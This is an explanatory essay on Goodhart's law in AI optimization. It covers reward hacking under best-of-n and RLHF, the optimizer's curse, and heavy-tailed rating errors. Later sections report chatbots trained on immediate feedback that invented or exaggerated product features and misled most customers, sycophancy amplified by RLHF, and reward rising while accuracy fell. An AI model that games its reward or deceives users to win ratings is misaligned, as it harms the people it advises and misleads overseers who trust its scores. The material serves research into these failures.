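If the best possible forecast has a correlation of 0.5 with outcomes, and the officials' ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with that forecast, ρ is again 0.2. Perfect raters could increase the gain from choosing the top-rated of 100 plans to at most 1.25, up from 0.50. In the research-idea experiment, the ratings were probably also limited by both reviewer error and unpredictable outcomes, since the reviewers overlooked some problems and could not have foreseen others.

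The city can detect rater error without waiting for the 2040s by asking a second panel to rate the same plans independently. Two panels that both made the best possible forecast would agree exactly, so any disagreement must come from error. If error is the only reason the ratings predict outcomes weakly, and the panels' errors are independent, the correlation between their ratings will be 0.04. Close agreement is harder to interpret, since both panels may be making the same mistake.

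### The optimizer's curse

In the example, the officials overrate the top-rated plan, which scores 12.5, even though their errors average zero across the pool. This happens because picking the highest rating favours plans with large positive errors. Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* for business decisions, where an executive picks the project with the highest estimated value.

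In the simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option and believes its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

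The curse weakens when the options differ in true value, because the top-rated option is then often the best one. But it weakens more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation. When the three true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, although the executive picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are two standard deviations apart, the average disappointment is 0.21 and the executive picks the best option 92% of the time.

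Auctions produce a similar effect, the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it. A review cited in *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that in a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. It also reports that bidders made some profit in auctions with three or four bidders but lost money in auctions with six or seven. Adding bidders raises the highest estimate, just as adding flood plans does.

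Disappointment is different from having chosen badly. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates several quantities called the winner's curse, and notes that regret, the loss compared with the best available option, depends only on which option someone selects. In both flood examples, the best of the 100 plans has an outcome of 2.51 on average and the city gets 0.50 on average, so the average regret is 2.01. Better forecasts could have prevented that regret if rater error caused it, but not if luck did.

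### Shrinking ratings toward the average

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision maker already knew about options of that kind. In the normal model, Bayes' rule gives

best forecast = pool average + w · (rating − pool average)

where w, the weight on the rating, is the variance of the best possible forecasts divided by the variance of the ratings. If luck is the only problem, w is 1 and the ratings need no correction. If error with a variance of 24 is the only problem, w is 1/25, and the top plan's rating shrinks from 12.5 to 0.50, which is what the plan will achieve on average. The correlation between two independent panels' ratings is an estimate of w, provided that the panels don't share errors.

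*Embedded Agency* says regressional Goodhart seems the easiest kind to beat, since you can "just use Bayes!" Bayes' rule removes the disappointment, but here it doesn't improve the choice. It multiplies every plan's distance from the average by the same positive number, so the highest plan stays highest. The city builds the same plan and gets the same 0.50.

The same is true in RLHF. Multiplying every reward by w has the same effect as dividing β by w, so the advisor moves in the same direction but less far, which in this model only loses some of the gain.

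Hu and Tang (2026) found something similar in practice in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had small language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept the best-scoring version if it beat the current one on a small set of test questions. In the main study, the final instructions' scores on that set overstated their accuracy on 600 other questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

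Shrinkage corrected most of the exaggeration. In a separate analysis with 16 questions, the winners' measured advantages over the other candidates were 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinking them brought the average within 0.6 points of the truth. But when Hu and Tang used a Bayesian rule to decide which rewrites to keep, the final instructions were no better than when they kept whatever scored higher.

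Shrinkage can still change a decision when one option is to do nothing. Suppose the average plan would leave the city one standard deviation worse off than its present defences, and the officials' errors have a variance of 24. The best-rated of 100 plans will appear 11.5 standard deviations better than the present defences, but its average outcome is −1 + 0.50, or half a standard deviation worse. By Hu and Tang's formula, a plan would need a rating above 24 before the city should expect an improvement. An error that affects all plans equally, such as underestimating construction costs, also matters here, although it doesn't affect the ranking.

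Their experiments carried this risk, since only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the current instructions. They also prove that if every candidate is equally harmful and each round uses fresh test questions, keeping the apparent winners makes the system steadily worse, even though every accepted change looks like an improvement.

### When some plans are harder to rate than others

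Shrinkage can change the ranking when ratings are noisier for some plans than for others. Suppose the officials rate a higher embankment at 2 and an untested floating barrier at 5. They know embankments well, so the error in that rating has a variance of 1, and w is 1/2. For the barrier, the variance is 24 and w is 1/25. Shrinkage lowers the embankment's rating to 1.0 and the barrier's to 0.2, so the embankment ranks first. Choosing the highest raw rating tends to favour plans the officials understand poorly.

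A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by about 20 coins in either direction, and the highest of them is 60. The commenter had put 45 coins in each of the nine, so anyone who trusted the label of 60 would have ended up with five fewer coins than the box labeled 50 held.

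The loss can be much larger when some estimates are noisier than others. Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, prove that choosing the highest estimate can then be arbitrarily worse than the best strategy. In their construction, a few options have very noisy estimates and the rest have exact ones. One of the noisy options almost always has the highest estimate, so the chooser gets something fairly ordinary and passes over excellent options whose value was known exactly. Subtracting a penalty proportional to each option's noise can fail just as badly.

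The best strategy is to choose the highest shrunken estimate, but that requires knowing how much the true values vary. People who don't know this can use a cruder rule proposed by Azizzadenesheli and colleagues. They draw a random noise cutoff, discard the options with more noise than that, and choose the highest remaining estimate. If enough options have fairly accurate estimates, the rule achieves at least a fixed fraction of what someone who knew every true value would get. It requires only a ranking of the options by noise, which officials could supply by saying which plans they found hardest to judge.

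One reason noise differs between plans is that some take longer to pay off. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* compares statistical predictions with the results of trials in developing countries over periods of 1 to 20 years. The noise in the predictions grew gradually and roughly linearly with time. If officials' forecasts behave similarly, a city should shrink its rating of a marsh that pays off in year 18 more than its rating of pumps that pay off in year 3.

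A single score from 0 to 10 doesn't show how sure the rater was, so a developer who wants to correct for unequal noise has to collect that information separately. The experienced forecasters' better sense of their own uncertainty would help here. The correction also depends on assumptions about how much true values vary. Mudd et al. (2025) propose a method for online experiments that gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor, partly to make the results less sensitive to those assumptions.

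### What the positive result depends on

In the normal model, more selection always raises the average outcome as long as ρ is above zero. A weak rating wastes most of the selection effort but does no harm. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes such a measure as "inefficient, but it's not doomed."

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* goes further, arguing that regressional Goodhart isn't an example of Goodhart's law at all, because the rating remains as good a guide at the top of the scale as it was lower down. That is a fair point about outcomes, but the gap between rating and outcome still grows with selection. With an error variance of 24, it rises from about 7 standard deviations for the best of 10 to about 18 for the best of 10,000.

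Even without bell curves, choosing highly rated plans still never gives a worse average outcome than choosing at random, as long as rater error is independent of outcomes. Such errors can hide the differences between plans, but they can't make bad plans more likely than good ones to get a high rating. But stronger selection may do worse than moderate selection if very large errors are common enough.

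Gao and colleagues point out that if normal, independent noise were the only problem, the gold score in their experiments could never have fallen as the reward model's score rose. It did fall, so at least one of the model's assumptions must have been wrong. The main ones are these:

- The correlation is positive in the pool that the developer is choosing from. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) defines its correlation in this way, over the behaviour of a stated reference model, and estimates it from a sample of that behaviour. A ρ from some other pool may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign.
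- The straight-line relation continues up to the highest ratings. The best of 10,000 plans has a rating 3.85 standard deviations above average. In a sample of 43, the size of the research-idea experiment, the highest rating would typically be about 2.2 above, so a study of that size can't check the relation where it matters most.
- Errors follow a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds only a very weak form of the law when they do. Other shapes can mislead even if every option has the same noise. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues give an example in which true values are 1 or −1 and errors are 10 or −10. An estimate of −9 can then only belong to a good option, and an estimate of 9 only to a bad one.
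- Errors are unrelated to what kind of plan it is. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* expects this to fail, because complicated plans tend to have larger effects and also to be harder to evaluate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a predictive model that is accurate on average and well calibrated, yet its top recommendation achieves nothing of the large benefit it predicts. The model's errors are concentrated where it has little data, and optimization leads straight there.
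- Selection picks among the advisor's plans without changing how the advisor writes them. Best-of-n satisfies this. Training does not, because an advisor that earns reward for overrated plans can learn to write more of them.

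## When stronger optimization makes outcomes worse

In the normal model, choosing from more candidates raises the average outcome whenever ρ is positive. Real pools may also contain a few candidates that raters badly overrate, and choosing from more candidates makes one of these more likely to be chosen. The average outcome can then rise at first and later fall, sometimes to below where it started.

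### One overrated answer in fifty

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Each answer's rating is 60% true quality and 40% a feature that raters reward even though it does no good.

| Answer | Share of pool | Quality | Useless feature | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
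| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

C is the worst answer but has the highest rating. Ratings and quality correlate perfectly across the other answers, and ρ is still about 0.88 when C is included, far above any correlation in the research-idea experiment.

Best-of-n returns C if it appears anywhere among the n candidates, and returns B only if all n are B. The expected quality of the winner is therefore

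0.4 + 0.5 · 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 · 0.49ⁿ

| | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Chance that C wins | 2% | 8% | 18% | 87% |
| Expected quality | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.47 |

With the first few extra candidates, A mostly replaces B as the winner. By n = 4, B wins only 6% of the time, so replacing it more often can improve the outcome only slightly, while each further candidate is another chance for C to appear. From n = 19 on, the winner is worse on average than an answer picked at random, even though its average rating is still rising.

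In Gans's own calculation, which concerns RLHF, expected quality also falls as the KL penalty weakens. It is 0.86 at β = 0.05 and 0.55 at β = 0.005, and it approaches 0.4, the quality of C, as β approaches zero.

This is extremal Goodhart. Higher-rated answers are better across 98% of the pool, and the relation fails only at the very top. A straight line fitted to the whole pool would predict a quality of about 0.91 for an answer rated 0.64. In a pool of flood plans, C might be a plan whose maps show no flooding because its model leaves out the tide. A study that followed up 43 random candidates, as many as the research-idea experiment had, would have a 42% chance of including no C.

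A negative correlation can also be misleading. Suppose A, B and C keep their ratings and shares but have qualities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. Raters now prefer the worse of the two common answers, and ρ is about −0.87. Best-of-n lowers the expected quality from about 0.7 to 0.64 at n = 4, but raises it to 0.90 at n = 100. This happens because ρ depends mostly on the common answers, while the result of heavy selection depends on the rare ones with the highest ratings.

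### Large errors that have nothing to do with quality

Gans's overrated answer is also the worst one. Large errors can spoil selection even when they strike good and bad plans equally often.

Suppose each rating is a plan's outcome plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation ρ between ratings and outcomes is then 0.71. If one plan in 1,000, chosen at random, gets an extra error of 20, ρ falls only to 0.65, and the best-rated of 100 plans still has an average outcome 1.6 standard deviations above the pool's. But that average drops to 0.97 for the best-rated of 1,000 plans, because the winner is usually one of the randomly overrated plans, and to 0.63 for the best-rated of 3,000. With 10,000 plans, the average rises to 1.06, because about ten plans are overrated and the best-rated of those tends to have a better outcome than the others.

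If larger and larger errors keep appearing as the pool grows, that recovery may never come. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study this case using the idea of a heavy tail. An error X has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

A bell curve has a light tail. An error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ has a heavy one.

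Kwa and colleagues study how the average outcome of all plans rated above a threshold changes as the threshold rises, assuming that rating errors are independent of outcomes. If the errors have a sufficiently light tail and outcomes have no upper limit, the average outcome rises without limit. If the errors have a heavy tail and outcomes have a sufficiently lighter one, the average outcome returns to the average of the whole pool, which is the same result as picking plans at random.

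The difference arises because, when plan quality and rating errors both follow bell curves, a plan with a very high rating is most likely a good one that the officials also somewhat overrated. If the errors are heavy-tailed, it is most likely an ordinary plan whose rating contains one enormous error.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

A KL penalty limits how much training changes an advisor's output probabilities, which is meant to keep the advisor away from strange, overrated advice. But the penalty doesn't account for how large the rating errors are. Kwa and colleagues prove that if ratings in the pool of advice have a heavy tail, an advisor can achieve an arbitrarily high average rating with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

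The construction takes a very high rating t and raises the chance of a rating above t to c/t, leaving the relative chances of everything else unchanged. This adds at least about c to the average rating. As t grows, the advisor changes its behaviour less often, and the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

With the 1/x³ tail, c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the original advisor would exceed a rating of t once in 10¹⁸ answers, and the new one does so once in 100,000. The new advisor's average rating is more than 10 points higher, at a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If ratings followed a bell curve, raising the average by 10 standard deviations would take 50 nats. In the other 99,999 of every 100,000 answers, the new advisor gives the same advice as the original, so outcomes hardly change.

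The theorem shows that such an advisor exists, but training may not find it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ratings and KL divergence would both grow large, in which case outcomes could still improve. They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that scores for text from an ordinary chat model roughly followed a bell curve. They then searched for text that the larger model would score extremely highly. Making a chat model produce the best text from this search 1% of the time would take about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results suggest that the rewards, and so the errors, are light-tailed, although a better search might find larger errors.

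The assumption that rating errors are independent of a plan's quality looks less safe. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which raters judge very good and very bad plans exactly, but their errors follow a bell curve for plans within one standard deviation of average. These errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Yet as selection gets stronger, the highest ratings increasingly go to ordinary plans, and the city ends up with nothing better.

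### Weak and strong Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish optimization that becomes useless from optimization that becomes harmful. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, explain the distinction through the correlation between ratings and outcomes among the top-rated candidates. As selection gets stronger, that correlation can shrink to zero, so that further optimization achieves nothing (weak Goodhart), or become negative, so that further optimization lowers the average outcome (strong Goodhart).

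The correlation between ratings and outcomes can vanish among the top-rated plans even while stronger optimization keeps improving outcomes. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that this happens when outcomes and rating errors follow bell curves, and they call it benign Goodhart. The top plans have such similar ratings that the ratings hardly distinguish between them, but all of them come from a better part of the pool.

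In one constructed case of strong Goodhart, worse plans tend to receive larger positive errors. Outcomes are never negative and average 1 across the pool. For one choice of error tail, plans rated above a high threshold m have an average outcome of about 1/m², so those rated above 20 average about 0.0025. Surprisingly, lighter error tails in this family make outcomes fall faster. So when errors depend on quality, their size is not enough to predict the result.

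| Rater errors | Average outcome under ever stronger selection |
|---|---|
| Light-tailed and independent of outcomes | Keeps rising if outcomes have no upper limit |
| Heavy-tailed, independent, and outcomes have a much lighter tail | Returns to the pool's average |
| Larger for worse plans at the top of the ratings | Can fall below the pool's average |

### Ratings from 0 to 10

A panel's score from 0 to 10 cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because it can never exceed 10. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents their catastrophic case. For bounded errors, a KL limit also provides a real guarantee. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows that if all errors lie within a range of width M, the gap between average rating and average outcome can change by at most

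M · √(KL / 2)

If errors range from −1 to 1, the gap can grow by at most 0.2 at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. This bound limits how misleading the ratings can become but doesn't guarantee that outcomes improve.

Strong Goodhart can occur even when ratings are bounded, as in Gans's example, where every number lies between 0 and 1. A bounded scale also tends to violate the assumption behind the reassuring results that rating errors are independent of a plan's true quality, since officials can't overrate a plan that deserves a 10 or underrate one that deserves a 0.

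In practice, the developer optimizes a reward model's output, which usually has no upper limit even if the panel's scores do. The developer could clip the output, but Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can create other errors. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to account for huge losses. Similarly, if the lowest rating for flood plans is "very bad", an advisor has no reason to prefer a plan that might flood some basements over one that might submerge a district when both would get that rating.

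### Measured rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the rise and fall in 2022, with a gold reward model standing in for people. Under best-of-n, the gain in gold score roughly followed

d · (α − β′ · d), where d = √KL

Here α and β′ are constants fitted to each reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α / (2β′) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. A curve that peaked at n = 20 would thus lose its whole gain by about n = 10,000. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the gold score falls because errors depend on quality, since the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. Answers that score far too high may do so because of features that make them worse.

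Other pools produce other curves. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four shapes:

- Outcomes improve throughout.
- They improve and then decline, as in Gans's example.
- They decline and then improve, as in the altered version with a ρ of −0.87.
- They decline from the start.

Wahi gives an example in which quality declines immediately. A scorer overrates the most common of five answers, which is worthless, so choosing the better-scored of just two candidates lowers the expected quality from 0.31 to 0.18.

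Khalaf and colleagues conclude that the curve has at most one turning point. This holds if the average outcome changes direction at most once as the rating rises. In the example with an extra error of 20, the average outcome changes direction twice, and the curve rises, falls and rises again. A developer who sees outcomes fall therefore can't be sure they will keep falling.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single request and made the score wrong only for the top few percent. Quality still rose and then fell as selection grew stronger. In another, they trained small reward models on a larger model's choices, with a quarter of the labels wrong. Some produced the same rise and fall. The scores from others conflicted with true quality throughout, so it was best not to select at all.

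Larger measurements followed in 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a gold model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on them, and tried best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates. The highest gain they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, the gain in quality, measured in standard deviations, can't exceed

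√(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of them relevant to a given request. Even if all are relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling imposed by the data by only 37%. When the labels contained no noise, the square-root form fitted the results of the two larger reward models significantly better than a plain logarithm did. For the smallest model, the two fitted about equally well. Either one means quickly diminishing returns.

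The gold model made the comparisons in that experiment, so more data brought the reward models closer to the true goal. For flood plans, more comparisons would bring a reward model closer to the officials' opinions, including any errors they share.

Outcomes can also worsen early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a training run on legal reasoning in which the average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50% to 33%. In a larger test at the end of training, 141 of 320 answers had changed from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right.

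### Errors that do no harm

Ratings can be very inaccurate without stronger optimization making outcomes worse. Wahi gives the example of a constant error, such as uniform optimism among forecasters, which leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. A constant error also has no effect in RLHF, because adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the trained advisor.

More generally, best-of-n depends only on the order of the ratings. If officials exaggerated large differences between plans and compressed small ones, but still ranked every plan correctly, best-of-n would select the same plan. Under RLHF, such distortions change how far the advisor shifts, but it still shifts toward better plans for each request.

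Rating errors do harm when they change the order of plans near the top. If plans rated 9.9 turn out worse on average than plans rated 9, selecting strongly enough to reach the 9.9s will make outcomes worse. A city could therefore safely choose between plans using ratings from officials who greatly overrate every plan by the same amount, since the order stays correct, but not ratings from officials who are accurate about nearly every plan and give top scores to one rare kind of bad plan.

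### Limits on optimization

If stronger optimization improves outcomes at first and then makes them worse, a developer can try to stop optimizing near the peak. Doing so requires some knowledge of outcomes, and when advice takes 20 years to play out, the developer won't have most of that knowledge until decades later.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2024) represents the measured reward and the true reward as two arrows separated by an angle. Training at first moves the agent almost directly along the measured arrow. When the agent reaches the edge of what is possible, it has to turn and follow that edge, which can raise the measured reward while lowering the true one. If the agent's direction makes an angle φ with the measured arrow, and the true arrow is at most θ from the measured one, the true reward is sure to rise as long as φ + θ is less than 90°. The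 paper's early-stopping rule ends training when that condition fails.

To calculate when to stop, the developer has to know an upper limit for θ. The cosine of θ works roughly like a correlation. If it were 0.3, θ would be about 73°, and the rule would allow only directions within 17° of the measured arrow. A weak link therefore means stopping early. Watching the ratings doesn't help because, as Wahi points out, quality may start to fall before the measured reward stops rising.

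**A smaller n.** In Gans's example the best n is 4, but that depends on how common C is. If C made up 0.2% of the pool, with A and B sharing the rest equally, the best n would be 8. If C made up 20%, it would be best not to select at all. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the best n from a sample of answers with both ratings and true quality scores. They also use a softer form of best-of-n, which picks randomly among the n candidates but favours those with higher ratings. Tuning how strongly it favoured higher ratings avoided the decline at large n.

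That tuning also needs true scores. Researchers who use a gold model can get thousands in an afternoon. The flood city would have to know how its highest-rated plans turned out, but it will build only one of them. It could have a more careful panel score the plans instead, but it would then be choosing the n whose plans that panel rates highest, which may not be the n whose plans turn out best.

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016. It chooses at random from a top-rated fraction of the pool instead of taking the highest-rated option. In Gans's example, choosing from the top half gives an expected quality of 0.88, higher than best-of-n gives for any n. The top tenth gives 0.80, and the top fiftieth, which contains only C, gives 0.4.

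A quantilizer that picks at random from the top-rated tenth of plans is at most ten times as likely to choose any given plan as a random draw from the whole pool would be. If the average plan in the pool would cause $1 million of unforeseen harm, the chosen plan will cause at most $10 million on average, however badly the officials rate plans. With heavy-tailed errors, the results of Kwa and colleagues still apply if the developer keeps shrinking the fraction, so the protection depends on the developer fixing the fraction in advance.

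To choose the fraction, the developer has to know how much harm ordinary plans from the pool cause. This is easier to learn than how the highest-rated plans turn out. If the advisor's ordinary plans resemble those engineers have built for decades, the city can look at old embankments. If they don't, it has to wait to see how the ordinary plans turn out too.

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, because finding it would require a precise description of the true goal. They recommend stopping early enough to leave a safety margin. If the pool contains no badly overrated plans, any limit gives up some improvement, but for best-of-n the loss is often small. At ρ = 0.2 in the normal model, going from 10 candidates to 100 raises the average gain from 0.31 to 0.50 standard deviations, while the chance of including a badly overrated plan that occurs once in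 1,000 candidates rises from 1% to almost 10%. Going to 10,000 candidates adds another 0.27 standard deviations and makes such a plan almost certain to appear.

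## How training on ratings rewards persuasion over soundness

Unlike best-of-n sampling, training can teach an advisor to exploit officials' rating errors by writing more of the plans they overrate. Such errors are likely with long-range advice because officials have to forecast how it will turn out, and much of what they know about that comes from the advice itself.

Suppose a flood plan includes the claim that a restored marsh will absorb a third of the river's peak flow. An official who knows little about marshes will expect less flooding and rate the plan higher, whether or not the claim is true.

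### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define two quantities that make the problem precise. A person talks with an AI system, then acts, then experiences the results. The person's utility is

U = Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what the person does, r is how much the person values the result, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later results less weight.

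- The foresight value is the utility the person expects, given what they believe about the world after the conversation.
- The hindsight value is the utility that a separate model of the world predicts, where that model's beliefs don't depend on the conversation.

Suppose an accurate description of a plan leads officials to expect savings of $50 million, and a glowing description of the same plan leads them to expect $90 million. The city carries out the plan either way and saves $50 million. With an accurate world model, the hindsight value is $50 million for both descriptions, but the foresight value is $50 million for the accurate one and $90 million for the glowing one. A rating given right after reading resembles the foresight value, so training on such ratings favours the glowing description. The advisor's words can change the hindsight value only by changing what the city does.

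Liang and colleagues point out that the world model can be inaccurate and still remove the incentive to distort, because its mistakes don't depend on how the advisor describes the plan. But training could still exploit those mistakes. If the world model overestimates the benefits of marshes, an advisor trained on its predictions will recommend too many marshes, however honestly it describes them.

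They also prove that feedback based on the first N steps of results approaches feedback based on all of them as N grows, because γ shrinks the weight of later results. This takes a long time when results are slow to appear. With a discount of 3% a year, the first five years of a 20-year plan carry only about 31% of the total weight.

### How training finds raters' errors

Adversarial Goodhart can arise from ordinary training, without any intent to exploit the raters. Best-of-n rewards any error in the ratings at hand, including one caused by an official's good mood that day. A reward model trained on thousands of ratings averages out the effects of mood and learns what raters consistently favor. Suppose 20% of the advisor's plans contain an exact cost figure, and the reward model scores those plans 0.5 points higher than otherwise similar ones. With a KL penalty of β = 0.25, the optimal policy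 multiplies the odds of an exact figure by e², or about 7.4, which raises the share of plans with one from 20% to 65%. This can happen even if the figures are no more accurate than before, the developer didn't ask for them, and the advisor doesn't know that they impress officials.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that whether training increases sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are wrong, depends on the covariance between agreement and reward among the original model's answers. To a first approximation, sycophancy grows if answers that agree with the user have a higher average reward than answers that don't. Real preference data suggests that they do. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed comparisons collected by Anthropic and found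 that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs.

Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that keeps training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. Such a penalty works only on a trait the developer has identified and can measure. Agreement with a belief stated in the request is fairly easy to spot, but unfounded optimism about year 15 of a flood plan is much harder to detect.

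### An illustrative model

A small model with invented numbers shows how training can do harm even when ρ is positive and selection helps. Each plan has two traits: soundness S, which is how good the plan is, and persuasion P, which is anything that raises ratings without making the plan better. Persuasion also does some damage, because a city that has read only about a plan's strengths won't prepare for its weaknesses. With L for luck,

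R = 0.2 · S + 0.8 · P

V = S − 0.5 · P + L

Across the untrained advisor's plans, S, P and L vary independently and follow bell curves with variances of 1, 0.1 and 5. The covariance of ratings and outcomes is 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.16. Ratings have a standard deviation of 0.32 and outcomes have one of 2.45, so their correlation ρ is about 0.20. By the selection formula, choosing the best-rated of 100 plans raises the average outcome by about 1.2 units, or half a standard deviation.

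Now suppose training can raise average soundness by s and average persuasion by p, at a cost of (s² + p²) / (2k). A larger k means stronger optimization. Maximizing the rating minus this cost gives s = 0.2k and p = 0.8k. The average rating then rises by

0.2 · 0.2k + 0.8 · 0.8k = 0.68k

and the average outcome changes by

0.2k − 0.5 · 0.8k = −0.2k

The table compares the two methods at the same increase in ratings.

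| Change in average | Best of 100 | Training with k = 1.19 |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | +1.56 | +0.24 |
| Persuasion | +0.62 | +0.95 |
| Rating | +0.81 | +0.81 |
| Outcome | +1.24 | −0.24 |

A developer who saw only the ratings could not tell these results apart. Selecting highly rated plans helps because the untrained advisor's plans differ much more in soundness than in persuasiveness, so a high rating usually indicates a sound plan. Training can go beyond these existing differences, and here it increases whichever trait raises the rating more for the same effort.

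The harmful result depends on the two traits being equally easy to change. If persuasion is c times as hard to change as soundness, the outcome changes by 0.2k − 0.4k/c, which is positive when c is above 2. An ideally optimized KL penalty would make c equal to 10 here, because moving a trait further than it usually varies takes a large KL divergence, and the outcome would improve. In practice, c could be above or below 2. Rewriting a paragraph to sound more certain is probably easier to learn than hydrology, and some recent training recipes have no KL penalty. The result also depends on how raters weight the two traits. If their weights add up to 1 and c is 1, training improves outcomes when the weight on soundness is above one third.

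Training can also change ρ. If the trained advisor's plans vary as much in persuasion as in soundness, with a variance of 1 for each, the same officials' ratings correlate with outcomes at about −0.10. A positive ρ measured before training can therefore become negative afterwards.

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a closely related problem with their multitask model, in which a worker divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Tying pay more closely to measured results draws effort away from the other tasks. For example, a school that pays teachers by test scores may get less of whatever the tests miss, so a fixed salary can be better than a bonus.

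Tasks compete for effort in their model, whereas in the example above training improves both traits at once. Adding competition to the example makes the result worse. If the cost is (s² + p² + sp) / (2k), so that raising one trait makes the other harder to raise, training lowers soundness by 0.27k and the outcome by 0.73k. A fixed salary corresponds to k = 0, which means not training on these ratings.

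### Chatbots that satisfied customers and misled them

Liang and colleagues looked for this pattern by training chatbots to give advice on choosing restaurants, online courses and products in an online marketplace. In the marketplace, each customer had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and three products to choose from. The chatbot had a table of each product's price and eight features, with some entries marked as unspecified. The customer couldn't see the features and had to ask.

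A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It talked with the chatbots of two stores, chose a product or bought nothing, and picked the store with the better service. The training data for each setting contained 10,000 of these comparisons. Customers who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and those whose product lacked the required feature got −1. For the rest, utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

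The researchers compared immediate feedback, where the simulated customer judged the service straight after the conversation, with hindsight simulation, where the customer first learned something about how the purchase turned out. The table shows marketplace results for chatbots based on Llama-2-7B. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains against a reward model, and DPO learns directly from the recorded comparisons. Both measures range from −1 to 1.

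| Algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something that lacked the one feature they needed. During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction climbed while utility fell. The same happened with chatbots based on Llama-3-8B that recommended restaurants and courses, and hindsight feedback improved utility there too.

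The chatbots mostly exaggerated or invented good features, or left out bad ones. One customer wanted the cheapest 8K television. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 set, although its table listed that set's resolution as unspecified. The one trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 set that did have 8K.

Simulated hindsight worked even with a poor simulator. PPO still produced a utility of 0.12 when the small chatbot's own underlying model predicted the results. Training with hindsight did not prevent every false claim, though, because customers never saw how the other products would have worked out. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that only a $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, when a $770 one did too.

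Training on shopping conversations alone also affected unrelated tasks. Accuracy on a test of detecting invented statements in answers to questions fell from 0.57 to 0.50 after training on immediate feedback, and was 0.58 after training with hindsight.

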